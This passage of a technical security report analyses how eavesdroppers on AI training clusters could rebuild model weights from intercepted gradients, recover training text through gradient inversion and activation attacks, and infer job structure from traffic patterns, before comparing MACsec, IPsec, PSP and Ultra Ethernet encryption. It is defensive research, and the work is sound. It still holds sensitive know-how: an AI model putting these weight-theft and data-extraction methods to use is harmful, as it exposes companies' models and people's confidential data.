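This shrinking depends on the kind of weight decay. Older versions of Adam added the decay to the gradient and then divided both by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, so weights with large gradients decayed less. Loshchilov and Hutter separated the decay from the gradient in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), which produced AdamW. With the older method, an error in the starting weights would also distort the attacker's copy of $m$ and $v$, and the error itself would shrink unevenly.

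Weight decay also means an attacker doesn't need to record the whole run. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) describes the weights as a moving average of past updates, in which old updates lose influence. The average covers roughly the last $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, or about 33,000 in the example. Bordt and colleagues calculated how much of each update remained at the end of three real training runs. In OLMo-7B, an openly documented language model, updates from the first 40 per cent of training had decayed to nothing. For Llama 3 405B, the same was true of the first 10 per cent. In a much smaller model with 124 million weights, even the random starting weights had not decayed completely.

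Bordt and colleagues caution that early training text can still influence the final model indirectly, by steering later training. This matters for forgetting but not for a replay, because the later gradients in the recording already reflect that influence. Someone who began recording OLMo-7B's gradients 40 per cent of the way through training could therefore, in principle, have come close to the final weights by starting from zero. The unknown values of $m$ and $v$ at that point would have faded within a few thousand steps.

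Some training software exempts certain weights from decay, such as those that rescale a layer's output, but their starting values are usually known because the software sets them to one or zero. The software generates random starting weights from a number called a seed, so someone with the same code and seed could reproduce them.

If rank 0 broadcasts the trained weights after a restart, an eavesdropper can copy them without needing the earlier recording. Large jobs fail often. *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites 112 failures in 90 days for OPT-175B, a model trained on 992 GPUs.

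### Missing steps and rounding

A missed gradient does the most damage in the middle of a run. An attacker who misses the last few hundred steps gets a slightly older version of the model, and errors from gaps near the beginning have time to fade if the run is long enough.

The error from missing steps depends on how similar successive updates are. If all updates to a weight were identical, missing 1 per cent of the steps would leave its total change 1 per cent too small. If the updates were as random as coin tosses, they would partly cancel out, and their sum would grow only with the square root of their number. Missing 1 per cent of the steps would then leave a typical error of $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10 per cent of the total change. Real updates lie between these extremes, so even a fairly small gap could leave a noticeable error.

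Occasional lost packets matter much less. A RoCE packet carries at most 4,096 bytes of data, or 2,048 gradient entries at two bytes each. AdamW updates each weight separately, so one missing packet affects no more than 2,048 of the 70 billion weights in the earlier example, as long as the attacker can still work out where the later packets belong.

Rounding also causes little error if the replay uses four-byte numbers. Near 0.02, neighbouring four-byte numbers are about 0.000000002 apart. Even if each of 100,000 steps added the largest possible rounding error in the same direction, the total would be less than 0.5 per cent of a weight of that size. If the errors were random, the total would be below a thousandth of a per cent. Two-byte numbers would be too coarse for a replay.

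### A replay by the cluster's operator

The closest thing to a replay in practice is *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a backup system built to save a copy of the model after every training step without slowing down the GPUs. A switch copies the finished gradient sums to separate servers without GPUs, which run AdamW on their own copy of the model. The servers receive no training data and run neither the forward nor the backward pass.

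To check the result, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained ResNet152, an image-recognition network with 60 million weights, for 500 steps on four machines. After each step, they compared the copy's weights and optimizer state with the originals to eight decimal places and found no differences. In another test, they stopped training at every second step and continued from the copy, and the loss curve exactly matched that of an uninterrupted run.

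Checkmate confirms that gradients and a known starting point are enough to rebuild the weights, and that differences in hardware don't have to cause errors. But the system has much help that an attacker would lack. Its copy starts from the same weights as the real model and uses the same code and settings. The researchers modified NCCL to mark each finished piece of the gradient exactly once and added sequence numbers so the servers could order the pieces. They also sent the gradients over TCP, not RDMA, and configured the network to prevent packet loss, because a missing gradient would make the copy invalid.

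Capturing the gradients of a large model also requires many connections. Meta trained Llama 3 405B in 128 data-parallel groups, each responsible for a different part of the model. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate that Checkmate would need two streams per group, or 256 additional switch ports and network cards. An eavesdropper who accepted small gaps might manage with one link per group, or 128 in total.

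Rebuilding the weights from captured gradients takes much less computation than training the model. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that it would take 166,000 server hours for Llama 3 405B, or about 128 servers running for 54 days. Training the model used 16,000 GPUs.

Yao and colleagues use gradients in a similar way in LowDiff, a system for recovering from failures. It occasionally saves a full checkpoint of the model and optimizer state, and between checkpoints it stores only the gradients. To recover, it loads the last checkpoint and applies the gradients stored since then. A gradient takes up a third as much space as the weights and AdamW's two statistics together. An attacker who obtained one full checkpoint could use later gradients in the same way to keep the stolen copy up to date.

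### Fine-tuning a public model

Many companies fine-tune a publicly available model instead of training one from scratch. The attacker then has the exact starting weights, and the final weights are the public ones plus the recorded changes. Fine-tuning is also much shorter than a full training run. A thousand steps for a 70-billion-weight model would produce 140 TB of finished gradients at two bytes per entry.

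Errors do less harm in this case because they affect only the difference from the public model. If the replay makes every change 10 per cent too small, the attacker still has a working model with most of the effect of the company's training. If an attacker captures only an eighth of the gradients and leaves the other weights at their public values, the model would still run but would probably behave more like the public version than the company's.

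If the starting model is secret, fine-tuning is much less exposed than a long training run. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, a thousand steps reduce the error in an attacker's estimate of the starting weights by only 0.1 per cent. The recording therefore contains the company's changes but almost no information about the starting weights.

Some companies fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. If these contain 200 million weights, a thousand steps produce 400 GB of gradients, which fits on a single drive. LoRA multiplies the matrices in pairs, and normally one of each pair starts at zero and the other at random values, so the attacker would also need those random values, for example from a broadcast at the start of the job.

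How much an attacker gains depends on how much of the model's value comes from the company's own training. A company that has slightly adapted a public model for customer service has less to lose than one that has spent months on reinforcement learning starting from a public model.

### Storing the recording and getting it out

A complete recording is far larger than the model. The table compares their sizes for the 70-billion-weight example, with two bytes per gradient or weight unless stated otherwise.

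| Data | Size | Time to send at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, once | 140 GB | 19 minutes |
| Weights and AdamW's two statistics, at four bytes each | 840 GB | 1.9 hours |
| Finished gradients for 1,000 steps | 140 TB | 13 days |
| Finished gradients for 10,000 steps | 1.4 PB | 130 days |
| Finished gradients for 100,000 steps | 14 PB | 3.5 years |

A recording of 10,000 steps is 1.4 petabytes, ten thousand times the size of the weights, and would fill 47 drives of 30 TB each. Someone would have to connect these drives near the tap or send the data elsewhere. At one megabit per second, the limit on outgoing traffic considered earlier, sending it would take about 355 years.

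An attacker could avoid storing the gradients by replaying them on site, as Checkmate does. The attacker would then need to keep only the 840 GB listed in the table and update it after every step. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests, a server with 28 processor cores updated a model with 6.7 billion weights in about half a second. At the same speed per weight, a 70-billion-weight model would take about five seconds, so one or two servers with enough memory could keep up with a job that takes ten seconds per step.

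So storage alone doesn't rule out a replay. But the attacker would need a computer inside or very close to the data centre that could receive about 14 GB per second for weeks without anyone noticing. Someone who could place such equipment there might find it easier to steal a checkpoint.

Tapping only some of a node's cables limits the attacker further. AdamW updates each weight independently, so a tap on one of the eight cables could in principle let the attacker rebuild an eighth of the weights accurately. For a model trained from scratch, an eighth of the weights is of little use, whether rebuilt from gradients or captured directly. To get the whole model, the attacker would have to record all eight cables throughout the run.

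Newer optimizers can make partial recordings even less useful. Muon, which several developers now use for large models, calculates each weight matrix's update from the gradient for the whole matrix, so someone with only an eighth of that gradient couldn't correctly work out even that eighth of the update.

### The Hermes attack

The experiment closest to an actual theft, *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), read weights from a cable on the PCIe connection between a computer's main processor and its GPU. The paper considers companies that sell devices containing a secret model, for example for surveillance or self-driving cars. A customer who wants to avoid the yearly licence fee has physical access to the device, and the weights cross PCIe unencrypted even if the processor and the GPU are well protected.

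The researchers placed a commercial measuring instrument on this connection and had the computer process one image. They tested three image-recognition networks on each of three NVIDIA graphics cards. All nine reconstructions succeeded, and the copies classified 10,000 test images with exactly the same accuracy as the originals.

| Network | Weights | Accuracy of original and copy | Time to reconstruct |
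|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 544,522 | 98.25% | 5 to 11 minutes |
| VGG16 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 11 to 17 minutes |
| ResNet-20 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 6 to 10 minutes |

These times don't include preparation. NVIDIA's software was closed and its data formats undocumented, so the researchers first had to study them using models they already knew. Only 1 to 2 per cent of captured packets were useful, and many arrived out of order. Their success suggests that undocumented formats only delay an attacker. NCCL gives even less protection of this kind because its source code is public.

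Zhu and colleagues captured the weights themselves, so their attack doesn't carry over directly to captured gradients. They didn't have to replay a training run or know any starting weights. Their method is closer to tapping a fully sharded training job or a transfer of weights to inference servers. All the data also crossed one connection in one computer, so they didn't have to work with only part of the traffic.

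The networks were tiny by today's standards. The 70-billion-weight example is about 4,700 times as large as VGG16, the largest of the three. The instrument could store 4 GB in each direction. That wasn't quite enough to capture another version of VGG16, which took up about 500 MB, because PCIe and the GPU add a lot of other data. Zhu and colleagues suggest using an instrument with more memory or capturing the model in several parts. Capturing in parts is practical for a finished model, which stays the same each time it runs, but less so for gradients, which change at every training step.

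Zhu and colleagues considered encryption difficult for ordinary GPUs, which had no circuits for it. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) describes NVIDIA's later Hopper generation as the first commercial GPU platform with confidential computing. When turned on, this mode encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU, so an instrument on the PCIe connection would no longer capture readable weights. The mode doesn't by itself encrypt the gradients that network cards send to other servers.

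### Evidence from federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train a model on their own data and send the results to a central server. *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks* (Maity and Chakrabarti, 2025) analyses an eavesdropper who listens to one participant's messages. If the participant sends complete models, the eavesdropper needs only one successful interception late in training, even if most attempts fail. If the participant sends only changes to the model, some protection remains even when the eavesdropper captures every message.

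Maity and Chakrabarti tested this with LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, and eight participants. The real model classified 55 to 63 per cent of test images correctly. An eavesdropper who started from zero and intercepted about half the messages reached 10 to 12 per cent, about the same as guessing among ten categories. Intercepting every message raised this only to about 13 per cent. The eavesdropper reached 20 to 30 per cent when starting from the participant's first real model.

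These results probably make a training cluster look safer than it is. The eavesdropper captured only one participant's messages, so it missed the changes the server made using the others' messages. In a cluster, a single all-reduce link carries nearly all the finished sums, which include every rank's contribution. The test also lasted only 30 rounds, while a long training run gives weight decay many thousands of steps to shrink an error in the starting weights.

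An attacker might instead try to infer the weights from the gradients, since every gradient depends on the current weights. *Local Model Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning and their Uses* (2022) examines a related problem for linear models, where gradients depend on the weights in a simple way. An eavesdropper needs a number of messages at least proportional to the number of weights to work out the model that best fits one participant's data. If the same were true of a language model with 70 billion weights, the attacker would need billions of messages, far more than the number of steps in any training run. Neural networks are not linear, so this does not prove the approach impossible, but it gives little reason to expect that far fewer messages would be enough.

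A limited search of research papers found no case of anyone rebuilding a large model from captured all-reduce traffic. This is weak evidence that nobody can do it, because a criminal or an intelligence agency that succeeded would have little reason to publish, and academic researchers rarely have access to a cluster where they could try.

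## What the traffic reveals about training data and the job

Accelerators compute gradients and activations from the training text, so someone who captures these values may be able to recover the text. This matters most when the text is confidential, as when a hospital fine-tunes a public model on patients' notes. Recovering text also takes much less recording than rebuilding the weights, because a single training step can be enough.

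### Searching for inputs that match a gradient

Some information leaks without any search. A language model has a table with one row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. In many models, a row has a nonzero gradient only if its token occurs in the batch, so the gradient reveals which tokens the text contains, though not their order.

Gradient inversion can recover the order too. The attacker invents a random input, computes its gradient with a copy of the model, and compares it with the captured gradient. The attacker then changes the input a little to reduce the difference, and repeats this until the two gradients match. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* introduced this search in 2019 with the objective

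$$(x^*, y^*) = \arg\min_{x',\,y'} \left\lVert \frac{\partial\, \ell(F(x', W),\, y')}{\partial W} - \nabla W \right\rVert^2$$

Here $F$ is the model, $W$ its weights, $\ell$ the loss and $\nabla W$ the captured gradient. The attacker's guesses are $x'$ for the input and $y'$ for the correct answer. Gradient inversion keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the data, the reverse of training. Words can't change gradually, so the attacker adjusts the words' embeddings and at the end picks the nearest word for each.

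In tests with BERT, an early language model, the search recovered three sentences from a conference website almost word for word after 30 rounds. Sending the gradients at half precision didn't prevent recovery. Adding random noise did, but only when the noise was strong enough to cut an image-recognition network's accuracy from 76.3 to about 45 per cent.

According to *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026), attacks that reconstruct training data from gradients assume full knowledge of the model's design and weights. With full sharding, an attacker can capture both weights and gradients from the same cables. In the first steps of fine-tuning a public model, the public weights nearly match the ones being trained. But an attacker who captures only gradients from a secret model would first have to reconstruct its weights.

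### Why large sums protect the text

The 2019 search worked well for one input but poorly for several. A batch of $N$ inputs has the same gradient in any of its $N!$ orders, which makes it hard for the search to converge on one order. Later methods for text added knowledge of language. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) describes one, LAMP, which alternates gradual adjustment with random changes to the words and uses a second language model to favour plausible sentences.

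DAGER, published in 2024, relies on algebra instead. When a layer multiplies its inputs $X$ by a weight matrix to produce $Y$, the gradient for that matrix is

$$\nabla_W \ell = X^{\top}\, \nabla_Y \ell$$

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the input vectors. If the text has fewer tokens than each vector has numbers, these sums fill only part of the space of possible vectors. The attacker can then check the embedding of each word in the vocabulary. If the embedding lies in that part, the word was probably in the text.

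The check fails once the input vectors span the whole space, because every word then passes. In the 70-billion-weight example, each token's vector has 8,192 numbers, so two texts of 4,096 tokens can be enough to span the space. Repeated words delay the failure somewhat, but a large training batch contains millions of tokens.

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) pushed this limit further. Its method first uses the gradients of individual attention heads, the components that relate tokens to each other, to shortlist likely words. It then builds candidate sentences from those words and looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the captured gradient. The table gives results for GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, scored from 0 to 100 by how much of the original wording appears in the right order.

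| Texts in the sum | Film reviews, DAGER | Film reviews, SOMP | Single sentences, DAGER | Single sentences, SOMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.4 | 89.3 | 92.9 | 96.3 |
| 8 | 39.2 | 73.5 | 87.8 | 94.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 76.4 | 84.8 | 89.7 |

DAGER still works well on a single long review, so mixing several long texts is a bigger obstacle than length alone. Li and Li report that SOMP recovers meaningful text even from gradients summed over 128 reviews, each truncated to at most 512 tokens.

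Large training runs combine far more texts than this in each step. Each step of the Solar Open run covered 13,440 texts, 105 times as many. No result here comes close to recovering text from such a large sum, but the sum may still contain the information needed. A batch of 1,000 texts with 4,096 tokens each has about 4 million tokens, while the example model's gradient has 70 billion entries. The large sum therefore protects the text mainly by making the search difficult, and better search methods could weaken that protection.

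Fine-tuning is more exposed because it often uses small batches and a public starting model. LoRA doesn't prevent the attack. *MineGrad* (2026) recovers the average embedding at each position of a batch from LoRA gradients, then picks the vocabulary words most similar to it.

### Partial sums reveal more than finished sums

In the reduce-scatter phase, the ranks send each other partial sums. The earlier four-rank example shows how these can reveal one rank's own gradient. Rank 0 started with 1, 2, 3 and 4 in positions a to d.

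| Position | Arriving at rank 0 | Leaving rank 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Nothing before rank 0 sends | 1 | 1 |
| b | 2220 | 2222 | 2 |
| c | 3300 | 3303 | 3 |
| d | 4000 | 4004 | 4 |

Someone who records the traffic entering and leaving a rank can recover that rank's complete gradient by subtracting the incoming values from the outgoing ones, however many ranks there are. Rounding adds some noise, especially if the ranks send two-byte numbers. A tap on only the outgoing link reveals much less. With 1,000 ranks, it captures one rank's own contribution for a thousandth of the gradient, the sum of two ranks' contributions for another thousandth, and so on.

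*Deep Leakage from Gradients* warns that any participant in a ring all-reduce could steal its neighbours' training data. But a participant sees only what its neighbour sends, so it would usually need help from the participant on the neighbour's other side.

The eight GPUs in a node normally add their numbers over NVLink before the result leaves the node, so a tap on all of the node's network cables would reveal the sum for eight GPUs. With Solar Open's batch, that sum would cover 224 texts, a sixtieth of the finished sum but more than the 128 that Li and Li tried. A company that fine-tunes a model with one or two texts per GPU would expose sums of 8 or 16 texts, well within the range of Li and Li's method.

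In-network reduction makes individual gradients easier to capture. Each rank sends its whole array to the switch, so a tap on the cable between them records that rank's gradient without any subtraction.

### Reading text from activations

Pipeline parallelism exposes the text to an eavesdropper more directly. The stages send each other a separate activation vector for every token, and these vectors aren't summed across texts, so a larger batch doesn't protect any individual text.

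*Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025) studies a model that several parties fine-tune together, each running one stage of a pipeline on its own computers. The attacker runs the third of six stages correctly, so the other parties notice nothing, but it keeps a copy of the activations that arrive from the second stage.

To turn these activations into text, the attacker trains a second model, the attack model. The attacker first runs public text through the early layers of the publicly available original model and records the activations. The attack model learns to predict text from activations using these pairs, called a shadow dataset. This works because fine-tuning hardly changes the early layers. For the same text, their activations before and after fine-tuning were almost identical, and even in later layers the similarity stayed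 above 50 per cent.

The researchers tested the attack on invented personal records. The table shows how many entries it recovered exactly.

| Model | Phone numbers | Email addresses | Birthdays | Home addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 25% | 55% | 100% | 56% |
| Bloom-7B1 | 42% | 62% | 99% | 57% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 16% | 42% | 95% | 41% |

Two older methods that prompt the finished model to repeat its training data recovered at most 18 per cent of email addresses and 1 per cent of phone numbers. Many of the new attack's wrong entries differed from the original by only a few characters.

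The attack depends on having a public model from the same family as the target. When Dai and colleagues built the attack model from a different family, its output for Bloom-7B1 and LLaMA3-8B became nearly useless. A secret model trained from scratch would therefore be much harder to attack this way. The attack model uses only the incoming activations, so someone tapping an unencrypted link between two stages could run the same attack. Encrypting the link would prevent this, but a malicious stage could still carry out the attack.

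### The 2026 attack suite

*LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, October 2026) provides a common set of tests for models split between machines. Its main experiment divides GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights, between a client that holds the text and a server that runs the later layers. During training, the client sends activations and the server returns a gradient for each one. Activations and gradients also cross the boundary between pipeline stages.

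The suite covers nine observation points. Three are on the link: activations, returned gradients and the shape of the traffic. The others are the server's weights, the model's outputs, leftover data in GPU memory, caches and timing, reasoning records returned by an interface, and the labels or properties of the data. Politis and Pappas later added control messages, stored logs and checkpoints, the routing data of mixture-of-experts models, the software supply chain, and application data such as system prompts.

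The main test used GPT-2, split after its sixth layer, and attacked 256 passages of 32 tokens each. The attacker had the public version of the client's layers and 32 public documents for practice. From activations alone, it recovered 94.2 per cent of tokens and 13.7 per cent of complete passages. Adding the returned gradients raised these figures to 97.4 and 37.8 per cent, because each gradient contains some information about the next token.

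The improvement is much larger for complete passages than for single tokens because a passage is complete only if every token is correct. If errors were independent, an attacker who recovered 94.2 per cent of tokens would recover $0.942^{32}$, or 15 per cent, of 32-token passages in full, and one who recovered 97.4 per cent of tokens would recover 43 per cent. An attacker who also had the client's fine-tuned layers recovered 58.6 per cent of passages.

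Rounding the gradients to eight bits made almost no difference. A defence that mixed each activation with one from an earlier batch cut the share of passages recovered in full to at most 1.5 per cent, but the attacker still recovered 83 to 91 per cent of the tokens and about half to two thirds of the names. That could still do harm if the text is confidential.

These figures come from tests on short passages with a fixed copy of a small model, not a live training run. The amount recovered also depends on the kind of text. A simpler attack recovered 63 per cent of tokens from Wikipedia passages and 65 per cent from program code, but every token of artificial clinical notes. Those notes followed fixed templates, so the result doesn't show how much the attack would recover from real patients' notes.

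### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption would hide gradients and activations from a tap, but an observer could still see which machines communicate, when, and how much they send.

The start time, duration, size and endpoints of each transfer are enough to work out how a job is organized, even without the transfer's contents. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that a cloud provider uses to find the causes of slow training. Customers don't tell the provider how they have set up their jobs, so the system works from switch records of these details.

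The system first groups GPUs that communicate with each other. It then merges groups that occupy the same servers, because traffic inside a server doesn't reach the switches. From one minute of records, it correctly identified 19 separate training jobs among 2,880 GPUs.

Next, the system examines the sizes of transfers between each pair of GPUs. Pipeline stages send messages of one constant size, while data parallelism produces transfers of several sizes at the end of each step. The system classified every pair correctly from one minute of records across five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each. It also reconstructed when each GPU was communicating or computing, to within 0.3 per cent of PyTorch's own measurements. It doesn't read the data, so encryption that leaves the endpoints visible should make little difference.

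An observer could also estimate the model's size. In a large ring, a node sends about twice the gradient's size per step, so 280 GB suggests a gradient of 140 GB. That means 70 billion weights if each gradient entry takes two bytes, or 35 billion if it takes four. Sharding changes the pattern, but an observer who recognizes it can adjust the calculation. None of this reveals the weights or the text, though a competitor might want to know the model's size and how long each step takes.

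### Measuring traffic by competing for a link

Someone without access to switch records can sometimes measure traffic indirectly. If two programs share an NVLink connection, one program's transfers slow down when the other is also using the link. *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) measured this on two V100 GPUs, where a transfer took about 28,000 clock cycles on a quiet link and 68,000 on a busy one. The spying program needed no special privileges and didn't have to share a GPU with its target.

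In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) used such delays together with NVIDIA's performance counters, which report how much data crosses a link. They distinguished 18 scientific and deep-learning programs with an F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false identifications, of up to 97.78 per cent. On Google's cloud, the counters also revealed activity in another customer's virtual machine. The researchers could tell which 3D character a graphics program there was drawing, with an F1 score above 88 per cent.

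Before the study, NVIDIA had released a driver update that can block ordinary users from reading the counters. But Zhang and colleagues point out that cloud customers can often install an older driver. Encrypting NVLink wouldn't hide the delays, because encrypted data occupies the link just as long.

Two programs can also use these delays to communicate secretly. The researchers sent about 70 kilobits per second this way. Copying a 140 GB model at that rate would take six months. They tested only the first two generations of NVLink and left newer ones, including those with NVLink switches, for later work. A large training job that occupies whole servers is less exposed.

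### What it would cost to hide the pattern

Padding every packet to full size would add little overhead but also hide little, because large transfers already consist mostly of full packets. Concealing when a job communicates and how much it sends would require each network card to send at a constant rate and fill the gaps with encrypted dummy data.

The time lost depends on the transfer rate. In the 70-billion-weight example with plain data parallelism, each card sends 35 GB per step. Suppose a step takes ten seconds, including 0.7 seconds for this transfer at line rate, and the GPUs don't compute during the transfer.

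| Constant rate per card | Time per step | Data sent per card and step | Dummy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 10.0 seconds | 500 GB | 93% |
| 200 gigabits per second | 10.7 seconds | 268 GB | 87% |
| 100 gigabits per second | 12.1 seconds | 151 GB | 77% |

Real jobs overlap much of the transfer with computation, so a lower rate would slow them less. At the full rate, the job loses no time, but its dummy data fills links that other jobs might need. The cards would also have to keep sending while the job was paused, or the pause would be visible.

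Hiding the endpoints would slow training far more. In a ring, each card sends to only one neighbour. To disguise which one, a card in a 60-node cluster would have to send equal amounts to all 59 other nodes, leaving a fifty-ninth of its capacity for real data. The 0.7-second transfer would take 41 seconds, and each step would take about five times as long. Uniform traffic would also suit these networks poorly, because engineers lay them out for uneven traffic. *UB-Mesh* (2025), a design for such a network, attributes about 97 per cent of training traffic to tensor and sequence parallelism, and gives chips that are close together the most bandwidth.

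Constant-rate traffic makes more sense on a link between two data centres. An outside observer already knows which sites the cable connects, and if the company has the fibre to itself, dummy data doesn't take capacity from anyone else.

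## How the network can be encrypted

Encryption can cover each cable separately, the whole path between two network cards, or the whole path between two accelerators. The choice determines which devices still handle readable gradients. Suppose a network card sends 4,096 bytes of a gradient to a card in another server in a single RoCE packet. In a cluster with two layers of switches, the packet may cross four cables and three switches. Without encryption, someone with access to any of those cables or switches can read it.

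### MACsec on each cable

With MACsec, the sending card builds the complete RoCE packet and encrypts it just before it leaves the port. The Ethernet header and a short MACsec header stay readable, but everything after them is encrypted, including the IP addresses, the queue pair number, the memory key and the gradient. The MACsec header contains a packet number, which the card uses for the nonce and the receiving port uses to reject replayed frames.

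A switch needs the IP header to choose the next cable, so it decrypts the frame, reads the header and encrypts the frame again with the next cable's key. On this route, devices encrypt and decrypt the packet four times, and the gradient is in plaintext inside all three switches. With a third layer of switches, a packet may pass through five switches. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI*, an article promoting encryption products from the chip designer Rambus, acknowledges that MACsec requires trust in every device along the path.

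MACsec keys are simple to manage because the two ends of each cable share a key, so a card has only one peer per port, however large the cluster is. At 400 gigabits per second, a card sends about 12 million full-size packets per second and would use up MACsec's original 32-bit packet numbers in six minutes. Fast links therefore need the later version with 64-bit numbers.

In 2026, Inavolu and Hasan demonstrated MACsec-protected RDMA on OCTEON, a data processing unit (DPU). A DPU is a network card with its own processor cores and operating system. A program on the server submits an ordinary RDMA request. The DPU copies the data over PCIe into a buffer in its own memory, where the Linux kernel's software version of RoCE builds the packet. A MACsec circuit then encrypts the packet on its way to the port.

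This demonstration is less relevant to large training clusters because it uses software RoCE. The DPU's kernel builds the packets, so it can send them through MACsec like any other traffic, but the data passes through an extra buffer and a processor, which RDMA hardware is designed to avoid. The slides describe the encryption as line-rate but give no measurements for the whole path.

Inavolu and Hasan also address the risk that a job starts on a server that lacks encryption without anyone noticing. Their DRANet-Sec software lets Kubernetes, a widely used system for assigning programs to servers, identify network devices that support both RDMA and MACsec. A program can then request both, and Kubernetes starts it only where they are available.

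### IPsec in the network card

IPsec keeps the gradient encrypted from one card to the other. The sending card builds the RoCE packet, inserts an IPsec header after the IP header, encrypts everything that follows and adds an authentication tag. Switches need no key because the IP header they use to forward the packet stays readable. The receiving card checks the tag and decrypts the packet before processing it as RDMA.

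The IPsec header contains a sequence number for replay protection and a number that identifies the key. The receiving card records which sequence numbers it has accepted, but only for recent packets, so it also discards any packet older than the record covers. In networks that spread packets over several paths, a genuine packet can arrive so late that the card discards it.

Encryption also hides the UDP source port, which switches use to distribute RoCE traffic over equally good paths. If all packets between two cards look alike to the switches, they may all be sent along one path and overload it. Operators can avoid this by adding an unencrypted UDP header outside the encrypted part, or by having the switches choose paths by key number instead.

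Taranov calls IPsec "unnatural" for RoCE because IPsec doesn't distinguish between queue pairs. In NeVerMore, users who shared a network card could therefore forge each other's packets despite IPsec. IPsec doesn't work on native InfiniBand, whose RDMA packets normally have no IP header.

### Keys for 100,000 network cards

Encryption between endpoints requires more keys than MACsec does. If every pair of cards in a cluster of 100,000 has its own key, the number of pairs is

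$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 99{,}999}{2} = 4{,}999{,}950{,}000$$

or about 5 billion, and each card has 99,999 peers. In *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking*, a Broadcom engineer, Vaidya (2026), gives up to 512,000 endpoints as the scale of a scale-out network, which would mean about 131 billion pairs.

Taranov counts 32 bytes of IPsec data per connection, half for a 128-bit key and half for the counter. For 99,999 peers that is 3.2 megabytes, which easily fits in main memory. But the network card needs the right entry for every packet, millions of times per second, and it has little fast memory. Cards already slow down with more than a few thousand queue pairs. The endpoints also have to agree on all these keys before communicating, and replace them regularly.

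Most training jobs need far fewer than 5 billion keys, because each GPU communicates with only some of the others. In a ring all-reduce, each GPU sends to one neighbour and receives from another. Expert parallelism across 64 GPUs gives each GPU 63 peers. Pairwise keys become hard to manage when many GPUs communicate with many others, when jobs start and stop often, or when every connection between two machines has its own key.

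Designers reduce this burden by having cards calculate keys instead of storing them. A key derivation function produces a new key from a secret key and some public information, such as a connection number. The same inputs always produce the same key, but nobody can work backwards from that key to the secret. A card can therefore store one secret key and recompute any key derived from it when a packet arrives.

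### PSP: receivers that store one secret

Google developed the PSP protocol for its own data centres. According to Google's *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source*, the company uses TLS for connections with users, IPsec between sites where it must work with other companies' equipment, and PSP for traffic within and between its data centres.

In PSP, the receiving card creates the key. It has a secret master key, chooses a 32-bit number called the security parameter index (SPI) for the connection, and derives

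$$K_{\text{connection}} = \text{KDF}(K_{\text{card}},\ \text{SPI})$$

where KDF is the key derivation function. Software on the receiving server passes the SPI and the derived key to the sender over a channel that is already secure. The sender encrypts with this key and writes the SPI into every packet. When a packet arrives, the receiving card reads the SPI and derives the key again. As LWN, a news site about Linux, explains, the SPI can travel in the open because it can't decrypt anything without the secret in the card.

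PSP encrypts the RoCE packet's original UDP header, RDMA headers and gradient. The IP header stays readable, as do the new UDP header and the PSP header that follow it. Switches can use the source port in the new UDP header to choose paths, which solves the load-balancing problem of plain IPsec. The sender can also leave the first part of the original packet readable, for example so that the operator can see port numbers. The receiving card decrypts the packet back into plaintext.

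A sender can't derive the keys because it doesn't know the receivers' secrets, so it must store a key for each connection. That could still mean 99,999 keys on one server. Google's servers can keep these keys in main memory and give the card the right one with each packet. This is harder with RDMA, where a single work request may cause the card to build thousands of packets. The key would have to be included in the request or stored with the connection's data on the card.

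The Linux kernel documentation page *PSP Security Protocol* describes the kernel's support for encrypting TCP connections with PSP. A connection starts unencrypted, and once both directions have keys, the kernel drops any further plaintext packets. RoCE traffic bypasses the kernel's TCP code, so this support doesn't protect it. The network card's RDMA hardware would have to apply PSP itself.

### Group keys in Ultra Ethernet

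The Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025), an industry group with more than 100 member companies, designed its Transport Security Sublayer (TSS) to remove the sender's list of keys too. TSS uses a "secure domain", a set of network cards that share one secret key. A domain can cover one job or several. A management program, often part of the software that launches jobs, creates the domain, gives each card an identifier and distributes the key. Each card then needs one key for the domain, or two while it switches from an old key to a new one.

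TSS belongs to Ultra Ethernet Transport (UET), a replacement for RoCE, so it can't encrypt a RoCE packet. The gradient would have to travel in a UET packet, which begins with similar Ethernet, IP and UDP headers. A readable TSS header follows, containing the domain number, a counter and, if needed, the sender's identifier. The card normally encrypts the remaining headers and the gradient, but an operator can leave some of those headers readable for monitoring. The card also authenticates the IP addresses, so nobody without the key can change them unnoticed.

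The specification offers three ways to use the domain's key:

| Mode | Key that encrypts a packet | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The domain key itself | Groups whose members trust each other |
| Cluster | A key derived from the domain key and the sender's identity | The same groups, with a separate key for each sender |
| Client-server | A key derived from the server's key and the client's identity | Many clients that must not read each other's traffic |

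All TSS cards have to support direct mode. Cluster mode has the advantage that it spreads the traffic over many keys. The sender and the receiver both calculate

$$K_{\text{sender}} = \text{KDF}(K_{\text{domain}},\ \text{epoch} \,\|\, \text{rekey} \,\|\, \text{sender})$$

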